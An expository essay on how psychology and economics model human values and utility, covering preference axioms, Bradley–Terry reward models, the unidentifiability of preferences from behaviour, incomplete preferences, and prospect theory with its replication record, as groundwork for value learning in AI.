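# Theories of Human Value and Utility from Psychology and Economics as Foundations for Modelling Values in Machines

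## What is a model of human values supposed to predict?

A model of human values describes what people care about exactly enough to predict what they will choose or how they will judge. Most such models come from economics and psychology. Economists represent what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Psychologists have mostly drawn up lists of values. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon built the first psychological theory of values in 1931 around six orientations, such as the economic and the religious. Milton Rokeach proposed 36 universal values in 1973, and Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values is now the one psychologists use most. Artificial intelligence researchers later took up the subject because a machine that acts or gives advice on someone's behalf needs some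 estimate of what that person would want or accept.

### Five terms

Researchers often use "value", "preference", "attitude" and "norm" as loosely as people do in everyday speech. An example shows how the four differ. Ruth, who cares about animals, is a guest at a dinner where the host serves veal, with a dish of lentils on the side.

A *value* is a broad goal or standard that a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations. Ruth's concern for animals is a value because it also shapes what she buys and how she votes. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. On this account, values differ from attitudes and norms because values are abstract and each person ranks them by importance.

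An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable judgment of a particular act, person or situation, such as Ruth's disapproval of serving veal. According to *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021), people can have attitudes towards anything they can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism, and attitudes can be positive or negative, whereas values are mainly positive. Values influence attitudes but don't fully determine them. In earlier work that the chapter describes, Hanel and others asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which equality and 22 other values mattered. For equality, some thought of equal pay and others of treating all children alike. It was rare for more than half of the participants in a country to give the same example. So Ruth's concern for animals isn't enough for a model to predict whether she minds the leather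 chairs.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another in a given choice. For example, Ruth would rather eat the lentils than the veal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference is comparative, while words like "good" evaluate one thing at a time. Ruth might dislike both dishes and still prefer the lentils.

A *norm* is a shared expectation in a group about what people should or should not do in a kind of situation. For example, guests are expected not to complain about the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists norms against theft and breaking promises, and norms about how close to stand to someone in conversation. A norm can differ from the attitudes of the people who live under it. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study in which every landlord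 interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

*Utility* is the number that a utility function gives to an outcome. If Ruth likes lentils best, bread next and veal least, and only the order matters, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 0, or 30, 7 and 1. Economists once understood utility as an amount of pleasure and explained preference by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists now start from preferences instead and construct numbers to fit them. This works only if the preferences are consistent in certain ways. A utility of 3 therefore doesn't mean that Ruth gets three units of enjoyment from lentils.

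### The task and its three targets

The input to a model of everyday values is a description of a social situation, sometimes with facts about the person judging it, such as age, country or answers to a questionnaire. The output is a judgment ("that was wrong", or 2 on a scale from 1 to 7) or a choice. Because people disagree, the most useful output is often a distribution of answers rather than a single one. Given only the situation, a model can at best predict what share of people will give each answer. If it also has facts about the person judging, it may be able to predict that person's answer.

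Suppose Dana has promised to help a friend move house. She then gets an offer of a shift that pays $200, and she cancels on her friend the night before, saying she is ill.

A model could be meant to predict any of three things about this story: whether people in Dana's position would cancel, whether people who hear about it would approve, or whether cancelling was good for Dana. Researchers often treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

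People's choices are the easiest to observe, so economists have relied on them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to states of mind, though most economists did not follow him. But a choice can reflect something other than how much the chooser likes the thing chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, even though her taste for apples would have been the same. A model based only on her refusal can get her next choice wrong, because she declined the apple to follow a norm against taking the last piece.

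Approval is an attitude, whether the act in question is one's own or somebody else's, and people's conduct can differ greatly from what they approve of. The sociologist Richard LaPiere reported in 1934 that he had witnessed tolerant behaviour towards Chinese people in the United States at a time when anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. Later research, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, is mixed on how far attitudes guide action. A person's beliefs about what *others* think they ought to do often matter more than their own attitudes. Fitting people's ratings of stories like Dana's is therefore not enough to show that a model can predict what they would do in her place.

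A model might instead predict what is good for a person, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. Philosophers also disagree about what well-being consists in. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say it is having certain goods, such as friendship or health, whether or not one wants them. A researcher building a dataset can record choices and ask for approval, but can't label an outcome "good for Dana" without at least tacitly taking a side in this dispute.

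Economists' standard way of connecting the targets is to infer preference from choice and welfare from preference. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume they can reliably infer people's preferences from their choices, and often count people as well off to the extent that those preferences are satisfied. Either inference can fail. The first fails in the case of Erna's apple, and the second fails when someone prefers a useless medicine because of a false belief about it.

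### Sotala's criteria

By 2015 a few researchers had proposed machines that would learn human values by observation, but they gave little guidance on how to tell whether a machine had learned the right thing. *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (Sotala, 2015) proposes eight criteria for judging a model of one person's values. The model should be useful for engineering safe AI, realistic about human psychology, and specific enough to test. It should explain how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate, and be consistent with existing findings in neighbouring fields. It should also account for inner conflict (such as an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it), values that change over time, and the extension of old values to new circumstances.

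American law illustrates that last criterion. It once gave landowners control of the air above their land without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Presumably landowners lost little that they cared about, but a model that stores "ownership extends upwards" as a preference, without the reasons behind it, cannot infer that.

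Sotala applied the list to the one proposal then known to him, a 2015 paper by Sezener that modelled a person as maximising a sum of rewards and had the machine search for the program generating those rewards. He judged it too general to test, with no evident room for inner conflict or change. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) revised the list, requiring a model to fit the full range of individual variation, including non-Western and autistic people, and to represent any value a person might hold. Sotala also defined values as concepts that have taken on good or bad feeling through past rewards, but conceded that this definition was not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Neither list sets a precise standard of accuracy, though the 2016 version requires that a model not get the behaviour of most typical test subjects wrong.

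### What alignment researchers have meant by values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from the field to find out what its researchers take values to be. The team started with four heavily cited papers, including OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members then read each remaining paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it, most of which offered two options plus "not applicable".

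The table gives the main results and two measures of how much the readers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of papers on which two readers gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the raw agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

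| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Relies on utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Does not say which group's values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Describes values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
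| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

The second and third rows largely describe one technique. Researchers typically gave a language model a prompt, collected two replies, and had human raters, other models or both pick the better one. In the most common version, they then trained a reward model, which learns from many such picks to score new replies, and adjusted the language model until its replies scored highly. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, states the underlying assumption that preferences are concrete instances of values, so a machine that matches the preferences must match the values too. But a rater's pick shows only which of two texts someone favoured, not what the rater would do in the situation the text describes or what would be good for anyone in it. OpenAI researchers acknowledged in a 2022 paper that they had aligned their model to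 the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters.

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between readers at around 85%, but raw agreement across the fifteen questions they tabulate averages about 70%. The low kappa for defining values makes that figure look less reliable than it is. Kappa is low because two readers who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time, and the actual readers agreed 75% of the time, only modestly better than chance. But even if the quarter or so of papers they disagreed on all did define values, more than half the sample would not.

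The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are based on better agreement between readers, but the sampling raised them. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them will tend to use the same method. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising, since maximising a learned score is built into the technique. The results on thin description and unchanging values are much weaker, because two readers of the same paper gave different answers almost half the time. That disagreement may be due as much to the difficulty of applying the questions as to the papers themselves.

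## When can a person's preferences be written as a single number?

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham took utility to be an amount of pleasure, which one could in principle add up over a life or a whole population. After Pareto's objection, economists adopted numbers that show only the order of a person's preferences, such as Ruth's 3, 2 and 0. These numbers are called *ordinal utility*. Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice became the theory of *revealed preference*, which requires only that a person's choices be consistent. If Ruth takes lentils when she could have had veal, she shouldn't take veal on another occasion when lentils are available.

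### Why an order is not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person's preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by an ordinal utility function exactly when the person can rank every pair of options and the rankings never run in a circle. An ordinal function is enough to predict choices between outcomes that are sure to happen, but not choices that involve chance. Suppose Ruth prefers lentils to bread and bread to veal, and she can have either bread or a covered dish that is equally likely to hold lentils or veal. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for lentils, bread and veal match her order, and so do utilities of 30, 7 and 1. With the first set, the dish averages 1.5, which is less than the 2 for bread, so she should take the bread. With the second, the dish averages 15.5, which is more than the 7 for bread, so she should take the dish.

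John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what more a person's preferences must satisfy before such averages mean anything. Write A ≽ B for "the person likes A at least as much as B", A ≻ B for "prefers A to B", and A ~ B for "is indifferent between them". Write pA + (1−p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The options can be lotteries themselves. The theorem has four axioms:

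- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1−p)C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0.

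The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who has A, but prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, would pay a little for each swap and end up with A again and less money. Continuity means that a person would risk any outcome, however bad, if it were unlikely enough. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. People who hold that some values must never be traded for money may really reject this axiom. People often violate independence in experiments, even though it sounds harmless.

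According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂, … are the lottery's possible outcomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0.

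The theorem doesn't imply that anyone calculates expected utilities, that u measures pleasure, or that what the person wants is worth wanting. A saint and a miser can both satisfy the axioms. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, but it needs more axioms.

### Measuring a utility with a gamble

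The continuity axiom suggests a way to measure utilities, which Frank Ramsey had already proposed in 1926. Take Dana's choice between helping her friend move and working the $200 shift. Suppose that the best outcome for her is to cancel, earn the money and have her friend believe she was ill. The worst is to cancel, earn the money and have her friend find out that she lied. Helping with the move lies in between. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and ask Dana how likely her friend would have to be to believe her before she was indifferent between cancelling and helping. If she answers 90%, then

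u(help) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If Dana thinks there is a 20% chance of getting caught, cancelling has an expected utility of 0.8, so a model can now predict that she will help.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the worst outcome gets 20 and the best 70, helping gets 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65. The best outcome has 1.11 times the utility of helping on the first scale and 1.08 times on the second, so that ratio depends on the choice of scale. But the step from the worst outcome to helping is nine times the step from helping to the best outcome on both scales (0.9 against 0.1, and 45 against 5). Ratios of differences are the same on every scale the theorem allows, because b cancels in the subtraction and a cancels in the division. Temperature works the same way. A rise of 20°C is twice a rise of 10°C, and it is still twice as large when both are converted to Fahrenheit, but a day at 20°C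 isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

Even these ratios should be interpreted carefully, because Dana's 0.9 depends both on how much she would mind getting caught and on how she feels about taking chances, and the method can't separate the two.

### Why two people's utilities don't add up

Suppose someone has measured utilities for Dana and her friend and wants to know which option is better for the two of them together. The obvious method is to add their utilities for each option.

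| | Dana | Friend | Total | Friend, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana helps | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Dana cancels | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Compared with cancelling, helping lowers Dana's utility by 3 and raises the friend's by 2, so cancelling has the higher total. Doubling the friend's utilities, or multiplying them by any number above 1.5, gives helping the higher total. The doubled numbers predict exactly the same choices by the friend, including choices between gambles, so the theorem gives no reason to use one set over the other.

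More data on choices won't determine the right multiplier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people could have identical preferences over every lottery even if one finds that the outcomes range from torture to excellent and the other finds none of them very good. One common fix is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. That treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for both people, which is an assumption about psychology or fairness that isn't part of the theorem. Anyone who averages utilities across people needs some such assumption.

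### From utilities to the chance of a choice

The theorem describes someone who always picks the better option, whereas real people vary from one occasion to the next. Economists and AI researchers often allow for this with the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(A) = exp(β·U(A)) / [exp(β·U(A)) + exp(β·U(B)) + …]

The sum in the brackets covers every available option. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking that option.

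Suppose that Ruth's utilities of 3 for lentils, 2 for bread and 0 for veal now measure differences and not just order, and that β is 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the rule gives her a 70.5% chance of taking lentils, 26% for bread and 3.5% for veal. With only two options the rule simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

Ruth then picks lentils over bread with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and lentils over veal with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. Researchers usually work backwards, from choices to utilities. If Ruth takes lentils over bread at 73 dinners in 100, they infer that the two utilities differ by ln(73/27)/β, or about 1/β. Reward models in AI mostly learn their scores this way.

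The softmax rule implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Lentils are 2.7 times as likely as bread whether or not there is veal. Erna violates this condition, because she declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. The rule also gives odd results for near-duplicates. If the host puts out a second, identical bowl of lentils, the chance that Ruth eats lentils rises from 70.5% to 83% under the rule.

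Working backwards also requires that how *often* people choose one thing over another shows how *much* better they think it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a counterexample in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only A-or-B choices can always find the language model a developer would like best, because the choices don't show whether one large improvement outweighs two small ones.

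To remedy this, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much money they would pay to replace one reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. A model trained on these amounts predicted other amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The first model should have had some advantage, since only it had learned from amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts didn't follow the logistic curve that they take Bradley–Terry to imply. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve describes the noise in repeated judgments of a single pair, and their figures pool thousands of different pairs. Before pooling, they divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. For one person this only changes the unit, but across five people it determines how much each person counts. They say they aim to model one developer's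 preferences, not a sum over people, but their data come from five people.

One number per option also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Someone might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group's majority preferences can run in a circle even when no member's do. If three people rank the cars ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) can represent such circles because it gives each reply a list of numbers instead of a single score. It outperformed Bradley–Terry reward models on several benchmarks.

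### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix the utilities

Even an observer who knew what Ruth would do in every possible situation could not tell from her behaviour alone whether she likes lentils best and chooses well, or likes veal best and always picks what she likes least. The softmax rule has the same ambiguity. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as utilities of −3, −2 and 0 with β = −1, because only the product of β and U enters the formula.

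Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They split a person into a reward function R, which plays the part of a utility function, and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Everything about the person's rationality and biases belongs to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

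(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) from the opposite wants. In fact any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward. Asking Ruth what she likes doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour.

This ambiguity is worse than the free choice of scale. Rescaling Ruth's utilities leaves lentils ranked first, but a machine that inferred −R would serve her veal.

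Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that this preference isn't enough to identify what a person wants. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward reverses the person's supposed preferences but adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some of the shortest explanations are also useless, such as that Ruth wants nothing and just behaves as she does. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person must be longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify where and how badly their choices go wrong.

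An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as choosing reasonably. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants. But people may not all share the same ones, since a 1984 study the pair cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways.

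It is implausible that Ruth secretly craves veal, and making β positive already rules this out. More realistically, people make the same mistake repeatedly. Sotala's addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. The softmax rule treats lapses as random noise, so if he lapses most days, it implies that he prefers the drug. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and thought, and giving more weight to choices they considered for longer. This may well rule out the perverse explanations, but it is itself a normative assumption.

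### Options that resist ranking

Many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. A well-known reason is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and Chang (2002) develops in *The Possibility of Parity*. In one example, someone compares a career as a lawyer (L) with one as a philosopher (P) and judges that neither is better. She prefers the legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary (L⁺) to L, but she may still not prefer L⁺ to P. If she doesn't, she can't have been indifferent between L and P, because L ~ P and L⁺ ≻ L together imply L⁺ ≻ P.

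One objection is that one career may be better, or the two exactly equal, and the person can't tell. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to tell her that she is mistaken about which drink tastes better to her. People don't have the same authority about which career is better, but Chang argues that a judgment reached after long and careful comparison can be positive evidence that neither is. This argument seems weaker, since careful people can also miss small differences between very unlike things.

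A third explanation, from John Broome, is that "better than" is vague and such pairs are borderline cases. Chang rejects this and argues that the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, a utility function can't represent the comparison, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

The small-improvement argument also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that a person who faces the choice many times takes the original legal job over philosophy half the time, and takes the better-paid legal job over the original one 95% of the time. By the formula, the extra $1,000 adds ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to β times the utility of the legal job, so she should also take the better-paid legal job over philosophy 95% of the time. If the argument is right about her, the figure will stay close to 50%.

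Such a result would refute the formula, but it wouldn't prove that her preferences are incomplete. She might have a complete ranking but judge two different careers much less reliably than two versions of the same one. Data pooled from many people would be even weaker evidence of incompleteness, because the same figures would appear if half of them loved law and half loved philosophy.

### Several numbers in place of one

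Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use incomplete preferences as one part of a broader case against what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment. Preferentists hold some or all of four claims: that utility functions describe, at least roughly, how people choose; that rational agents maximise expected utility; that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Smart and colleagues take up this critique and trace the use of preferences as a stand-in for values back to revealed preference theory.

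Some of the critique concerns what a formula can express. AI researchers often calculate the utility of a course of events by adding up a reward for each moment, which depends only on the situation and the action taken at that moment. Dana's Saturday shift then gets the same reward whether or not she made a promise on Thursday, unless the description of Saturday includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it can fit any behaviour. For example, one could explain everything Dana ever did by giving a utility of 1 to exactly the life she led and 0 to every other.

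Another objection is that preferences leave out reasons. Ruth may pass over the veal because she cares about animals, because her doctor advised against it, or because she dislikes the taste. Her preference is the same in each case, but her reason might affect how she responds to an offer of chicken or to the leather chairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose, as a direction for research, modelling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by several standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

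They also list ways to represent preferences with gaps. The simplest gives each option several scores, called a vector, and ranks one option above another only if it is at least as high on every score and higher on one. Suppose the scores are pay and interest:

| | Pay | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8 | 4 |
| Lawyer with $1,000 more | 8.1 | 4 |
| Philosopher | 5 | 7 |

The better-paid legal job ranks above the original one, and neither legal job ranks above or below philosophy, as in the small-improvement argument. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial order*. Other representations give each option a range of utilities instead of a single one, or record preferences that hold only under certain conditions, such as preferring red wine if the main course is meat.

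Partial orders, however, often make no prediction. If options have ten scores that vary independently, one option will be ahead on all ten in only about one pair in 512. To predict a choice in the other pairs, a model needs a rule for weighing the scores, and fixed weights would turn them back into a single utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the weighing depend on context and let the model sometimes give no answer. This may well describe people more accurately, but learning how the weighing changes takes far more data.

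### Utility as a summary or a standard

Defenders of utility functions can reply that a utility function is a summary of choices. On this view, people behave *as if* they were maximising one, and nobody needs to have one in her head. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this makes completeness nearly automatic, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. Philosophers still argue over this reading of preference. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, maintain that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists observe. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes recent attempts to revive the view that preferences are just patterns in choice.

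Thoma (2020) makes one such attempt in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She concedes that economists must refer to a person's mind when they describe the *options*, but holds that they can still define preference by choice. Erna's choices could then be consistent, because she declined "the last piece of fruit" but would have accepted "an apple from a full basket". But to describe the options that way, someone must already know that Erna cares about taking the last piece, and the model was meant to predict what people care about. An as-if summary must also be compact and predict new choices. Fitting past choices isn't enough, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

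Another defence treats the axioms as a standard of consistency that people should meet, whether or not they do. This defence is weaker for completeness than for transitivity. Someone with a gap in her preferences might swap the better-paid legal job for philosophy, then swap philosophy for the original legal job, and end up worse off than when she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Most decision theorists ask only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. A standard of consistency also doesn't predict what inconsistent people will do.

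Both sides accept that a single number works better for some choices than for others. The encyclopedia calls completeness plausible for a set of investment portfolios, but questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people will usually weigh everything on one scale within a narrow task. It is easy to compare two wages for the same shift, but harder to weigh $200 against a promise, as Dana has to.

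## Do people's choices show stable preferences, and do they track well-being?

Measuring Dana's utilities with a gamble assumes that she already has preferences and that they stay the same when someone asks about them differently. Inferring her welfare from her choices also assumes that she chooses what is good for her. Psychologists and economists have tested these assumptions since the 1950s, mostly with gambles for money, because an experimenter can state exactly what a gamble offers.

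### Allais's two choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that causes trouble for expected utility. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the payoffs in millions of francs:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 100 for certain | B: 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | C: 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

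Allais thought that very prudent people would choose A and then D. No utility function allows this. Set u(0) to 0, which the free choice of scale permits. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), and so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100), which is the opposite. The violated axiom is independence. A and B both contain an 89% chance of 100 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under the axiom, this swap shouldn't change anyone's ranking.

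Mongin argues that Allais was making a point about how a rational person may choose, not about how people do choose. Decision theorists did not treat his example mainly as evidence that expected utility describes people badly until around 1980. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a version with hypothetical prizes of about 2,400 Israeli pounds, a little less than a typical family's monthly income. In the first choice 82% took the sure amount, in the second 83% took the gamble with the bigger prize, and 61% did both.

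Kahneman and Tversky tested a simpler pair of choices, also based on Allais. Out of 95 people, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the *common ratio effect*. It violates independence too, because the second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options.

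### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, *prospect theory*, changes expected utility in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and not as levels of total wealth. They also weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both parts a formula. The value function is

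v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses,

and the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the coefficient of *loss aversion*, usually written λ, so losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100. The weighting function gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little, so that a 1% chance of a prize has a weight of 5.5% and a 99% chance has a weight of only 91%. All these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts.

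Suppose that someone offers Dana a coin flip in which she wins $150 or loses $100. To apply expected utility, assume that she has $20,000 and that her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook choice. Then

EU(flip) = 0.5·ln(20,150) + 0.5·ln(19,900) = 9.9047,

against ln(20,000) = 9.9035 for refusing. She should accept, and the offer is worth about $25 to her. Under prospect theory, refusing has a value of 0, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss, and

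V(flip) = 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 57.5 ≈ −24,

so she should refuse. A more sharply curved utility function would let expected utility predict a refusal as well, but at a price. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever.

The weighting function accounts for the Allais paradox. Going from certainty to a 99% chance lowers the weight by 9 points, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by less than 1. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, if the sure 2,400 pounds has a value of 1, the risky alternative has a value of 0.92, so the formulas predict that people will take the sure amount. In the second choice, they predict that people will take the gamble with the bigger prize, which has a value of 0.346 against 0.339. Both predictions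 match what most people chose.

But the parameters don't generalize well. For Allais's original payoffs, they make gamble B worth 1.49 times the sure 100 million, so they predict that everyone would take B. The exponent came from gambles with prizes of up to $400 and shouldn't be expected to hold for fortunes. The estimates don't even match some of the students' own answers. The formulas imply that a person needs a possible gain of about $274 to accept a coin flip that could lose $100, but the median student asked for $202.

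### How well the findings hold up

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated most of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results matched the original for 94% of the questions. Of the 13 comparisons between questions that the theory was built to explain, 12 replicated, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses.

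Ruggeri and colleagues also found that 91% of pairs of answers were compatible with prospect theory and about 44% with expected utility. This comparison makes prospect theory look better than it is, because three of the four possible patterns of answers to two two-option questions counted as compatible with it, against two for expected utility. People answering at random would therefore have scored 75% and 50%. Stronger evidence for prospect theory is that 47% of the pairs fitted it alone, where random answers would give 25%, and only 9% showed the opposite pattern.

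The Allais paradox is less robust than the theory it inspired. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and called it fragile. The paradox tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky options split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

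Some of the common ratio effect may be noise. Suppose a person follows expected utility apart from the random variation in the softmax rule, and chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 about 80% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so she will choose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000 only 59% of the time. Her underlying preferences satisfy independence, but an experimenter who saw the drop from 80% to 59% might conclude that they don't. McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They asked people to put a money value on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

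Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise biases the valuations too. They propose counting only cases where the majority switches sides, because in the models they consider, noise can shrink a majority but not reverse it. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures are 10%, apparently because earlier researchers had focused on gambles where the effect is strongest.

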